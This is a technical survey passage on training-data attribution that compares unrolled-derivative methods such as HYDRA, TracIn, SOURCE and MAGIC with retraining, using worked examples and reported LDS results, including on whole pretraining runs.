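Deleting the example would lower the loss by about 1, but the derivative at $\beta=1$ predicts a fall of 6.6. The slope is $1+10\cos(1000\beta)$, which swings between −9 and 11 as the weight changes by a few thousandths. The derivative is correct, but it describes a ripple in the loss that is too small to matter.

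The product of factors shows how a training run can produce such ripples. If a displacement grows by 5% per step in some direction, the product over 1,000 steps exceeds $10^{21}$. A real displacement cannot grow that much. Instead, a tiny change in one weight leads training to a different set of parameters, and another tiny change leads it to yet another set. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients of standard training routines were often infinite and generally did not help improve the training set-up.

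They call a training routine *metasmooth* if its metagradient changes slowly as the choices behind it change. To measure this, they train three times: once as usual, once after a small change to the set-up, and once after twice that change. For each parameter $j$, let $p_j$ be its movement from the first model to the second, and $q_j$ its movement from the second to the third. The *empirical metasmoothness* is

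$$\hat S=\frac{\sum_j|p_j+q_j|\,\operatorname{sign}(p_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(q_j)}{\sum_j|p_j+q_j|}.$$

A parameter counts as $+1$ if it moves the same way both times and $-1$ if it turns back. The score is the average of these values, weighted by how far each parameter ends up from where it began. If one parameter goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 1 to 0.5, the score is $(2-0.5)/2.5=0.6$. A score of 1 means every parameter with nonzero weight kept its direction. Three unrelated sets of parameters, drawn at random from the same distribution, would score about zero.

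The measure takes little compute and doesn't depend on computing a metagradient, so it can be used to tell a rough training routine from a bug in the differentiation. But it is crude, because it checks a single random direction and ignores how much the size of the movement varies. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it was still informative, using ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They followed the metagradient to adjust the pixels of 1,000 training images, trying to raise the validation loss. This worked better when the training routine was more metasmooth.

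### Making training smoother

Standard ways of training ResNet-9 were not metasmooth. Training became smoother when the network was wider, its output was scaled down, and its batch normalisation layers (which standardise the signals inside the network) came before the nonlinear steps instead of after them. Batch size also affected smoothness. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, Engstrom and colleagues used metasmoothness to choose Adam's $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ and the learning rate. Training was less smooth with a much larger $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$, or with a learning rate far above or below the chosen one.

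These changes make attribution less useful for explaining an existing model, because the scores describe the altered training routine and one usually can't go back and move the model's batch normalisation layers. Some evidence suggests that findings from a smooth routine carry over to a standard one. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to corrupt 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images so that a smooth routine would produce a bad classifier. The corrupted images cut accuracy from 92% to 78% under the smooth routine and from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard one. Most of the damage carried over, but this was a large, coordinated change, so it is weak evidence about whether the two routines would rank ordinary training examples in the same order.

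Ilyas and Engstrom also describe a simpler workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps, treat the result as the starting point, and attribute only what happens afterwards. This made training smooth, but it drops every term from the early steps. In the three-point example, starting after the first step changes the score of $x=5$ from −1.60 to −1.19. Starting after the second changes the score of $x=1$ from −0.126 to +0.003, so an example that helped the run now appears to have very slightly harmed it.

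An example that appears only in the first few hundred steps gets a score of zero, however much it affected the model, while one that appears again later keeps the terms from its later appearances. The same limit applies to fine-tuning, as in the language-model experiments in *MAGIC*. The scores there cover the fine-tuning examples but not the pretraining data, which affects only the starting weights.

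## Can unrolling be made cheaper?

An exact backward sweep replays the whole training run for each query. Much of the computation goes into the factors $I-\eta_tH_t$, which propagate an example's effect through the later training steps. The earliest approximations omit these factors. A later method, SOURCE, replaces them with averages over long stretches of training, and work from 2026 keeps them exact but uses each sweep for many queries.

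### Leaving out the curvature

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, set the Hessian of the training loss to zero. Without weight decay, every factor becomes the identity matrix, and the score is

$$-\sum_{t:\,m\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\nabla\ell_m(\theta_t).$$

Without weight decay, each push would then keep its full size until the end of training. HYDRA still includes the curvature from weight decay, which is known and constant, so every push shrinks slightly at each later step.

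Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn. It also leaves out the factors, but takes the query gradient at the same step as the training gradient:

$$-\sum_{t:\,m\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell_m(\theta_t).$$

(Both papers give helpful examples positive scores, so the formulas here have the opposite sign.) Each term approximates how much the query loss changed at step $t$ because of example $m$. The scores of all the examples add up to roughly the total change in the query loss during training. TracIn therefore divides the actual change in loss among the examples, whereas the unrolled derivative describes what would happen if one example's weight were different.

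For the three-step run in the three-point example, which stops at $w=1.314$, the scores are as follows.

| Example | Exact derivative | HYDRA | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.35 |
| $x=1$ | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.39 |
| $x=5$ | −1.60 | −2.26 | −3.34 |

The query loss fell by 3.08 in this run, while the TracIn scores add up to −3.39. Both shortcuts rank the examples correctly but exaggerate the sizes of their effects, because they ignore how a change at one step alters the gradients at later steps. If $x=5$ had pushed $w$ up less at the first step, $w$ would have been lower afterwards, and the later gradients would have been larger and made up part of the difference.

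The error grows with the length of training. Suppose the run continued until $w$ reached 2 and stayed there. The exact score of $x=5$ would settle at −1. At every further step, $x=5$ would still push $w$ up by 0.3, and the other two points would push it down by a total of 0.3. HYDRA and TracIn would both add −0.3 to the score of $x=5$ at each of these steps, so their scores would fall without limit even though the model no longer changed.

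Garima and colleagues argue that TracIn is better than measuring the effect of deletion when the training data contain near-copies, because deleting one copy may have no effect even when the copies together have a large one. This is a good argument against deleting single examples, but it has less force against derivatives with respect to example weights, because the small scores of a hundred copies can add up to a large one.

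Almost nobody runs TracIn at every step. The usual version, TracInCP, adds up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints, as if training visited each example once between checkpoints. It needs one gradient per training example per checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), notes that TracIn almost always gives two identical training examples different scores, because training meets them at different times, while TracInCP gives them the same score. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement, since another run would use another order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Both points can be right, because an estimate that ignores the order of one run can still miss much of what happened between checkpoints.

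The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels to plausible wrong ones and ranked the images by how much each influenced its own loss. TracInCP, using only the last layer's gradients, found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, while classical influence functions found fewer than half. The mislabelled images TracInCP identified differed between checkpoints, with more deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th. The result is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment does not test whether the scores predict the results of retraining.

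HYDRA has a proven error bound, but it is very loose. With a constant learning rate, the bound is the largest curvature divided by the weight-decay coefficient, times a limit on the size of the derivative itself. If the largest curvature is 1 and the coefficient is 0.001, the bound is a thousand times that limit. Chen and colleagues also state that the error vanishes when the learning rate decays exponentially, but the three-point example contradicts this. With a rate that starts at 0.1 and halves at every step, and negligible weight decay, HYDRA's derivative for $x=5$ settles at 0.93, while the true derivative settles at 0.75.

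In the HYDRA paper's own experiments, removing the Hessian gave results close to the full calculation and made one of the experiments 971 times faster. Memory is still a problem, because HYDRA has to store a vector as large as the model for every training example it scores, or else save the parameters at every training step.

Bae and colleagues tested both shortcuts against retraining on a small network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. TracIn had an LDS of 0.20 and HYDRA 0.16, while classical influence functions with EK-FAC reached 0.30 using only the final checkpoint. So for a network trained close to convergence, following the trajectory did not make up for ignoring curvature.

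### Replacing steps with segments

SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation), which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the curvature but treats it as constant for long stretches of training. It estimates the unrolled derivative averaged over random choices of batch, starting from fixed initial parameters, so the exact steps at which the run used an example no longer matter. With $N$ training examples and a learning rate $r$ that multiplies the batch's average gradient, each example changes the parameters by an average of $-r/N$ times its gradient per step.

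The derivation makes three approximations:

1. Divide training into segments. Within a segment of $K$ steps, replace the learning rate, the Hessian of the average training loss and the example's gradient with their averages $r$, $\bar H$ and $\bar g_m$.
2. Treat the Hessians and gradients at different steps as statistically independent, so that the average of a product is the product of the averages. In a real run they are correlated, because successive steps start from nearby parameters.
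3. Treat separate segments as independent in the same way.

A whole segment now multiplies any earlier displacement by the same factor $K$ times, and for a small learning rate

$$(I-r\bar H)^K\approx e^{-rK\bar H}.$$

The pushes that the example makes within the segment form a finite geometric series, because a push at the start passes through $K-1$ factors and a push at the end through none:

$$r\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-r\bar H)^j\,\bar g_m=\big(I-(I-r\bar H)^K\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g_m\approx\big(I-e^{-rK\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g_m.$$

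Call the first matrix $S_\ell$ for segment $\ell$, and call $A_\ell$ the matrix that multiplies $\bar g_m$ in the last expression. With $L$ segments, the score is

$$\frac{df}{d\beta_m}\approx-\frac1N\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}S_L\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,A_\ell\,\bar g_{\ell,m}.$$

Each segment adds to the example's effect, and every later segment shrinks that contribution. Both matrices have the same eigenvectors as $\bar H$, so they act on each eigenvector's direction separately. In a direction of curvature $s$, a later segment multiplies an earlier effect by $e^{-rKs}$, and a segment adds the example's average gradient multiplied by $(1-e^{-rKs})/s$. The table gives both factors for $rK=10$, for example 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The last column is for comparison with damping.

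| Curvature $s$ | Fraction a later segment keeps | Multiplier within a segment | $1/(s+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

In a flat direction the multiplier is $rK$, so it stays finite even when the Hessian is singular. HYDRA without weight decay would use a multiplier of 10 in every row, which is ten times too large at a curvature of 1.

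The table can also be used to work out how much of an early example's effect survives later training. Suppose a second segment of the same length and curvature follows. At $s=0.01$, the multiplier falls only from 9.5 to 8.6, but at $s=1$ it falls almost to zero. If the second segment uses a different dataset, the curvature of that dataset's loss determines how much is forgotten. The example's effect therefore persists almost fully in directions where the second loss is flat, even if the first loss curves sharply there.

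### Damping from the length of training

The last two columns of the table are close because $(1-e^{-rKs})/s$ behaves much like $1/(s+\lambda)$ with

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{rK}.$$

The two quantities agree when the curvature is zero and when it is very large, and in between their ratio never exceeds about 1.3. A single segment therefore gives nearly the same score as damped classical influence, except that it uses the Hessian and gradient averaged over the run instead of the final ones.

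In this formula, damping does more than make a matrix invertible. It also reflects the length of the training run. Parameters can't move far along flat directions in a short run, so those directions should count for less, and a shorter run needs more damping. The formula also gives the damping value, which someone would otherwise have to tune. With an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, the implied damping differs between parameters and is largest where the steps are smallest.

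In the three-step run, with the losses summed without dividing by $N$, $rK=0.3$ and $s=3$. SOURCE with one segment gives scores of 0.18, −0.15 and −1.49 for the points 0, 1 and 5. Exact unrolling gives 0.24, −0.13 and −1.60, and the classical formula gives 0.74, 0.18 and −2.07. SOURCE gets the sign of the score for $x=1$ right because its average gradient includes the early steps. Most of its remaining error comes from the exponential, which only roughly approximates three large steps.

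### How SOURCE runs on a network

Bae and colleagues saved 6 checkpoints per run and grouped them into 3 segments for the early, middle and late parts of training. They averaged the training gradients and the EK-FAC approximations of the Hessian over the checkpoints in each segment. EK-FAC suits this method because it gives the eigenvalues directly, and the two functions of curvature only need to be applied to those.

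EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose eigenvalues are never negative. This keeps $e^{-rK\bar H}$ bounded, but SOURCE therefore leaves out the growth that negative curvature causes in exact unrolling.

SOURCE with every checkpoint takes about $C$ times as much compute as classical influence with EK-FAC, where $C$ is the number of checkpoints (6 in these experiments). A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and fits EK-FAC once to each average model. It takes $L$ times as much compute as classical influence, where $L$ is the number of segments (3 here). Queries that arrive together can share the training gradients.

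SOURCE needs saved checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps, so it can't be used with only a finished model. It also relies on curvature staying fairly steady within each segment. Bae and colleagues warn that this may not hold when pretraining large transformers, because gradients and Hessians can change drastically. Using more segments would help but take more compute.

### Tests of SOURCE against retraining

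The experiments covered regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, with models ranging from 560,000 parameters to GPT-2's 120 million. To compute the LDS, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data for each task and retrained the model 5 to 100 times on each half. The results on FashionMNIST were as follows:

| Method | One model | Average over ten models |
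|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Classical influence, EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

With a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. One segment often worked well, and three usually worked better.

To test models that had not converged, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the targets in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. Classical influence functions had outperformed TracIn on the converged models, but here they did worse, and SOURCE did best. The same gap between SOURCE and classical influence appeared for linear models, and it narrowed as training continued. Linear models have no competing minima that could explain the gap, so this is fairly direct evidence that stopping early caused it.

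The experiments with two-stage training used rotated handwritten digits and pictures in different styles. In the digit experiment, a network learned digits at 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then digits at 30 degrees. In the picture experiment, a network learned cartoons, photographs and sketches, then paintings. The queries came from the second stage, and each method had to score examples from the first stage. Classical influence and TRAK had to score the pooled data, while SOURCE used one segment per stage and again did well. In these harder settings, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods even when they averaged over ten models.

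Bae and colleagues also ran their deletion test, which checks whether retraining without a method's top-ranked training examples flips a correct prediction. They used 100 test examples for each of four classification tasks, with several deletion sizes and three seeds each. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples flipped more predictions than removing any other method's, and the advantage was largest in the non-converged and two-stage settings.

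Part of SOURCE's advantage over classical influence may come from damping alone. Bae and colleagues used a damping of only $10^{-8}$ for classical influence. The formula $1/(rK)$ implies about 0.002 for their standard FashionMNIST run, after allowing for momentum, and about 0.04 for the three-epoch version. Using those values might have closed some of the gap. Wang and colleagues did use the damping that SOURCE implies for classical influence in their later comparison. But better damping could not separate two stages of training, so the two-stage results are stronger evidence for using segments.

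The exception to SOURCE's lead was ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where SOURCE no longer had the highest LDS when every method averaged over ten models. It still did best there in the deletion test. EK-FAC's weakness on convolutional layers is a likely cause. Wang and colleagues replaced the EK-FAC solutions inside SOURCE with more accurate ones from ASTRA, which raised the LDS in most settings, with an especially large gain for ResNet-9.

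### Sharing exact sweeps among queries

SOURCE saves computation by approximating the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact derivative that MAGIC computes and approximates across queries instead. The exact scores for $k$ queries form a matrix $Y$, with a row for each query and a column for each training example. MAGIC needs one backward sweep per row. The new methods use a smaller number of sweeps, $B$, and estimate the rest.

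They rely on the fact that a sweep is linear in its starting vector. If the sweep starts from a weighted mixture of query gradients, it returns the same mixture of rows:

$$\sum_q z_q\nabla f_q(\theta_T)\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_q z_qY_q.$$

$B$ sweeps produce $B$ such mixtures. The estimate for each query is the combination of these mixtures closest to that query's true row.

That combination depends on the dot product of the unknown row $Y_q$ with each mixture $u$, which can be computed without knowing the row. The dot product is the rate at which query $q$'s measurement changes when all the training weights change together in proportion to $u$. A single forward pass through training can track how such a change moves the final parameters. Multiplying that movement by each query gradient then gives the dot products for all $k$ queries. The forward pass comes from Gunn's *How to sketch a learning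 algorithm* (2026), which uses it to predict a model's outputs after a small set of examples is deleted.

In the three-point example, one sweep is enough for any number of queries, because the model has one parameter and all the rows are therefore multiples of each other. In the three-step run, the scores for a query at 7 are 3.37 times those for the query at 3, and the forward pass recovers that multiple. A network has many more independent directions, and any part of a row outside the $B$ mixtures is lost.

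The choice of mixtures depends on what the scores are for. The first method, MAGE, aims to reconstruct $Y$ with a small total error, so it picks mixtures that capture as much as possible of the total squared size of the query gradients. The second, SPELL, aims to give every query equal importance, as the LDS does, so it divides each query by an estimate of its row's length and updates that estimate after every sweep.

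The two aims diverge because row lengths vary so much. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the lengths spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter of rows accounted for over 99% of the total squared length. With 500 sweeps, MAGE's error was 0.45% for the whole matrix but averaged 45% per query, because it reproduced the longest rows almost perfectly and captured little of the shortest. The short rows were still informative, since MAGIC's LDS was 0.88 for the shortest quarter, against 0.35 for MAGE and 0.59 for SPELL.

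The tests used a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues retrained each model 300 times, leaving out a random 1% of the data each time and keeping every other random choice fixed. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries.

| Choice of mixtures | CIFAR-10, 50 sweeps | CIFAR-10, 100 sweeps | Stories, 50 sweeps | Stories, 100 sweeps |
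|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Single queries, unmixed | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

MAGIC, with a sweep for each of the 500 queries, reached 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on the stories, so a fifth of the sweeps gave about half of its accuracy. Choosing the mixtures better would help little. The best 50 directions for a close stand-in for the LDS, chosen with full knowledge of $Y$, gave only 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on the stories. Scores vary too much between queries for 50 mixtures to summarise them.

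Every sweep also needs a forward pass through the whole run, although the abstract describes the methods as running "at no extra cost". At MAGIC's reported 3 to 5 training runs' worth of computation per sweep, 100 sweeps take the equivalent of 300 to 500 training runs, before counting the forward passes. Exact scores for all 500 queries would take 1,500 to 2,500. For someone who cares about only 50 queries, running MAGIC on those 50 is the better choice. Sketching makes sense when every query matters and rough scores are enough. The lengths of the query gradients are available before any sweep and show almost exactly which queries will have the longest rows.

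The experiments leave out EK-FAC influence, TRAK and SOURCE, which can all handle hundreds of queries with far less compute. Their published LDS values come from a different test, which removes half of the data and averages over random seeds, so nobody yet knows whether 100 exact sweeps give better scores for 500 queries than SOURCE does.

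## How far do exact unrolled scores agree with retraining?

Exact unrolled scores predict the results of retraining almost perfectly when the run is fairly short, about 1% of the data is removed, and retraining repeats every random choice of the original run. The one published attempt to use them on a whole pretraining run from scratch failed. In an 86-million-parameter model, agreement with retraining disappeared over a stretch of only 400 steps.

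### Tests on short runs

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 for 600 steps, fine-tuned GPT-2 for four epochs on 4,608 passages of Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples. They widened the ResNet-9 and scaled down its output, which makes training smoother. For each model, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and compared the predicted losses with the actual losses on 32 to 50 queries.

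With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9, 0.97 for Gemma-2B and close to 1 for GPT-2. Of the two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC, the better one reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and neither did better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately. The baselines' predictions were wrong by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them to plot them alongside MAGIC's.

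Agreement falls as more data is removed, and it was clearly lower when 20% was removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to the linear extrapolation from the full dataset. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with results from the usual LDS test, which removes half of the data.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own implementation. They had to choose a batch size, which the original paper did not give, and they used a different value of Adam's $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$, a setting to which the method is sensitive. Their run took 288 steps. With 400 retrained models and 50 queries, they obtained these scores:

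| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned with LoRA for about 1,000 steps, mostly on text that stands in for hazardous biological knowledge. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. The top of the ranking was therefore informative in a longer run of a much larger model, but random removal is a weak baseline that a cruder method might also have beaten.

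Validation with very few subsets can look stronger than it is. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia editing affects the values of language models, reports a rank correlation of 1.00 in each of ten MAGIC runs. Each correlation is based on only five subsets, and a random ranking of five would be perfect once in 120 tries. The reported p-value, below $10^{-23}$, is impossible for a ranking of five. Ten perfect results are still good evidence of close agreement within each run. The study used ten seeds because a pilot had suggested that scores from a single seed contain noise that this kind of check misses.

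### Why the other methods score so low

These comparisons favour MAGIC because their target is one fixed run. TRAK, EK-FAC and SOURCE estimate how the data affects a model on average over random choices such as the order of the batches. Removing 1% of the data from one run also has effects that depend on that run's batch order and starting point. MAGIC can predict those effects because it differentiates through that same run.

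Ilyas and Engstrom make the point with a standard decomposition. If $f$ is the true measurement after retraining and $\hat f$ the prediction, the expected squared error over random choices is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A method that predicts the average can reduce only the first term. Fixing the random choices makes the variance zero, but it doesn't make such a method more accurate, because the fixed run still differs from the average.

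This handicap can be large. With one run per subset, even a perfect prediction of the average would reach an LDS of only about 0.48, given the seed noise that Vary and colleagues estimated for ResNet-9. But the handicap explains only part of the gap between MAGIC and its rivals, because EK-FAC also reached only 0.25 for ResNet-9 in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who did not use a single fixed run as the target. A developer who wants to know what a new run would do without certain data should therefore expect a smaller gap than 0.96 against 0.25, but probably still a gap.

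### A whole run from scratch

The language models in these tests all started from pretrained weights. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, instead trained GPT-2-style models from random weights, so that they could ask which data gives a model a new skill. Half of the training text came from the web. The other half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats, which they call families. For a problem that starts at 17, multiplies by 2 and adds 6, the formats are:

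- *worked examples*, which set out each step in the format of the final test;
- *verbal procedures*, which describe the same steps in sentences;
- *code traces*, which write them as assignments to a variable;
- *primitive facts*, which give separate sums such as 88 × 2 = 176 and never chain them.

The test consisted of 200 problems that require addition and then multiplication, an order that never appears in the training data. Control models trained without arithmetic solved none of them. The query measurement was the loss on the answers to such problems, and each block of 512 training tokens received one score.

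The main 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps and solved 189 of the 200 problems. During MAGIC's backward sweep through this run, the vector it carries back through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Such growth sounds mild, but it compounds:

$$1.004^{30518}\approx10^{53},\qquad 1.005^{30518}\approx10^{66}.$$

The usual 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about $3.4\times10^{38}$. A vector that starts with length one passes this limit after about 22,200 steps at 0.4% growth per step, or 17,800 steps at 0.5%. Because the sweep runs backwards, it loses the scores of the earliest blocks. At 0.5%, and assuming one pass through the data, the blocks from the first 12,700 steps would have no finite score. That is 42% of the run, close to the share Lee and colleagues observed.

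A 64-bit format can hold numbers up to about $10^{308}$, so it would prevent the overflow. But a derivative as large as $10^{50}$ could not predict the effect of any real change in a block's weight.

Lee and colleagues limited the length of the vector during the backward sweep, which leaves the training unchanged. Every score was then finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each figure was computed from 12 subsets, which gives a correlation a sampling error of about 0.3. The test therefore rules out the near-perfect agreement seen in short runs but cannot distinguish weak agreement from none. Limiting the vector's length also changes how much early blocks count relative to late ones, so the resulting scores are no longer the exact derivative.

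Raising $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ keeps Adam's derivative smaller, but a model trained with $\epsilon_{\text{root}} = 10^{-4}$ solved none of the arithmetic problems. No value that Lee and colleagues tried produced both a model that could do arithmetic and scores that stayed stable for the whole run.

### Short windows

Lee and colleagues next continued training from a saved checkpoint for a short window of steps on new blocks, and scored only those blocks. For a model with 152 million parameters, they ran four such windows of 100 steps each. They tested each window with 48 retrainings, each of which left out a random 1% of that window's blocks.

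| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range over eight queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

Gradient similarity, computed at the starting checkpoint, did far worse than MAGIC. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 on four windows of the smaller model and 0.13 and 0.21 on two windows of the larger one, while MAGIC reached 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retraining runs. Gradient similarity still produced a sensible-looking ranking, with arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, so a plausible ranking is poor evidence that the scores predict anything. Lee and colleagues also planned to test SOURCE and TrackStar but obtained no scores from either within their computing budget.

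On the 86-million-parameter model, longer windows had lower LDS. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Larger batches also seemed to help, with an LDS of 0.08 at 64 blocks per step and 0.97 to 0.99 at 512. But all the 512-block windows lasted only 25 steps, and covering the same amount of data with 64 blocks per step takes 200, so window length could also explain the difference. A 100-step window with 512 blocks per step would separate the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues did not run one on this model.

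Overflow cannot explain the failure at 400 steps. Growth of 0.5% per step multiplies a vector by about 7 over 400 steps, which is far below the limit of the number format. Even if growth was several times faster inside the window, the numbers would have stayed finite, so the prediction failed well before the arithmetic overflowed.

The scores for the successful windows also apply to training that branched off from one of the model's checkpoints, not to the original run. The 152-million-parameter model had originally trained in batches of 64 for 91,553 steps, while its windows used batches of 512, a constant learning rate and blocks that the original run had not yet reached. Given the result for batches of 64 on the smaller model, the original run's steps may be much harder to attribute.

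Scores from a window also leave out any data the model trained on before that window. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. Afterwards, the code model solved 130 problems and the web model solved 26. Scores from windows inside the arithmetic phase had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but they cover only arithmetic blocks, so they cannot explain the difference.

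### Single blocks and whole families

A block's rank in one run barely predicts its rank in another. Lee and colleagues compared four windows that used identical blocks and differed only in batch size, optimiser or the value of $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$. The rank correlations between their scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Runs with different seeds agreed no better, and their top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

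Patterns across families were much more stable. Lee and colleagues measured them with *tail lift*, which is a family's share of the 5% most helpful or most harmful blocks divided by its share of all blocks. Chance would give a lift of 1. Worked examples and primitive facts had high lifts in both tails across seeds, settings and model sizes, as long as the model was still learning the skill.

They then deleted whole families and retrained from the checkpoint where the 152-million-parameter model solved 17 problems. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs. The table compares the lifts in the 100-step window from that checkpoint with the number of problems solved after deletion, averaged over three seeds.

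| Deleted blocks | Helpful-tail lift | Harmful-tail lift | Problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 143.7 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random selection | – | – | 148 |

(The web figure is not comparable with the others. Removing 3,200 blocks deletes each arithmetic family entirely but only a quarter of the web text, and it leaves a larger share of arithmetic in the data.)

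Worked examples can be indispensable and still supply many of the most harmful blocks, because a block's score describes a small change in its weight while all the other blocks stay in place. The worked examples share one format and the same operations, so the model can learn both just as well with one block fewer. The score therefore reflects the effect of that block's particular problems, which may raise or lower the query loss. These effects are large because worked examples closely resemble the query, but they mostly cancel. The average score of each family was small and changed sign between windows.

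Deleting the whole family removes what its blocks have in common. Suppose that training on $k$ blocks of worked examples leaves a loss of $1/(1+k)$ on what they have in common. With 3,200 blocks, summing the derivatives predicts that deleting them all would raise this loss by 0.0003, but the true rise would be almost 1. The scores in the window were accurate for removing 1% of the blocks over 100 steps, and that accuracy does not extend to removing a whole family for eight epochs.

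Part of the collapse may reflect format rather than arithmetic, since worked examples are the only family written like the test. The model solved 17 problems before the deletion and none after further training without that format. But deleting primitive facts, which don't share the format, still led the model to solve 22 fewer problems than random deletion did.

Ranking the four arithmetic families by tail lift gives the same order as ranking them by how much deleting each one raises the query loss. Lee and colleagues report this as a perfect rank correlation, but two orderings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The harmful tail also gives the same order as the helpful one, so tail lift may show how strongly a family affects the query loss, but it does not show whether the family raises or lowers it.

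### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tried to separate the sources of error in unrolling. Their ground truth is the change in the final loss when one example is left out of one update and everything else in the run stays the same. They distinguish errors in describing the training procedure, errors from approximating its effects, and errors from the computer, such as rounding. The errors from the computer were small.

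Unrolling formulas misdescribed training mainly by assuming the wrong optimiser. Most assume SGD, while most current models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate form of weight decay. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW that tracks the optimiser's two running averages as well as the model's parameters. The table gives the rank correlation with the true effects for models trained with AdamW.

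| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

For the small network trained with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula reached 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047. The benefit therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimiser.

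With the optimiser matched, the error depended mainly on the learning rate and on how many steps remained after the example, and each factor increased the effect of the other. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, doubling the number of passages, which lengthened the run from 48 to 96 steps, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At $10^{-5}$, the same change lowered it only from 0.810 to 0.785.

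Their derivation suggests why agreement can vanish thousands of steps before anything overflows. A first-order formula tracks a small displacement of the parameters, and at each step it drops a term roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square of that displacement. If the displacement grows by some factor per step, the dropped term grows by the square of that factor. The error therefore catches up with the estimate, possibly while both are still small.

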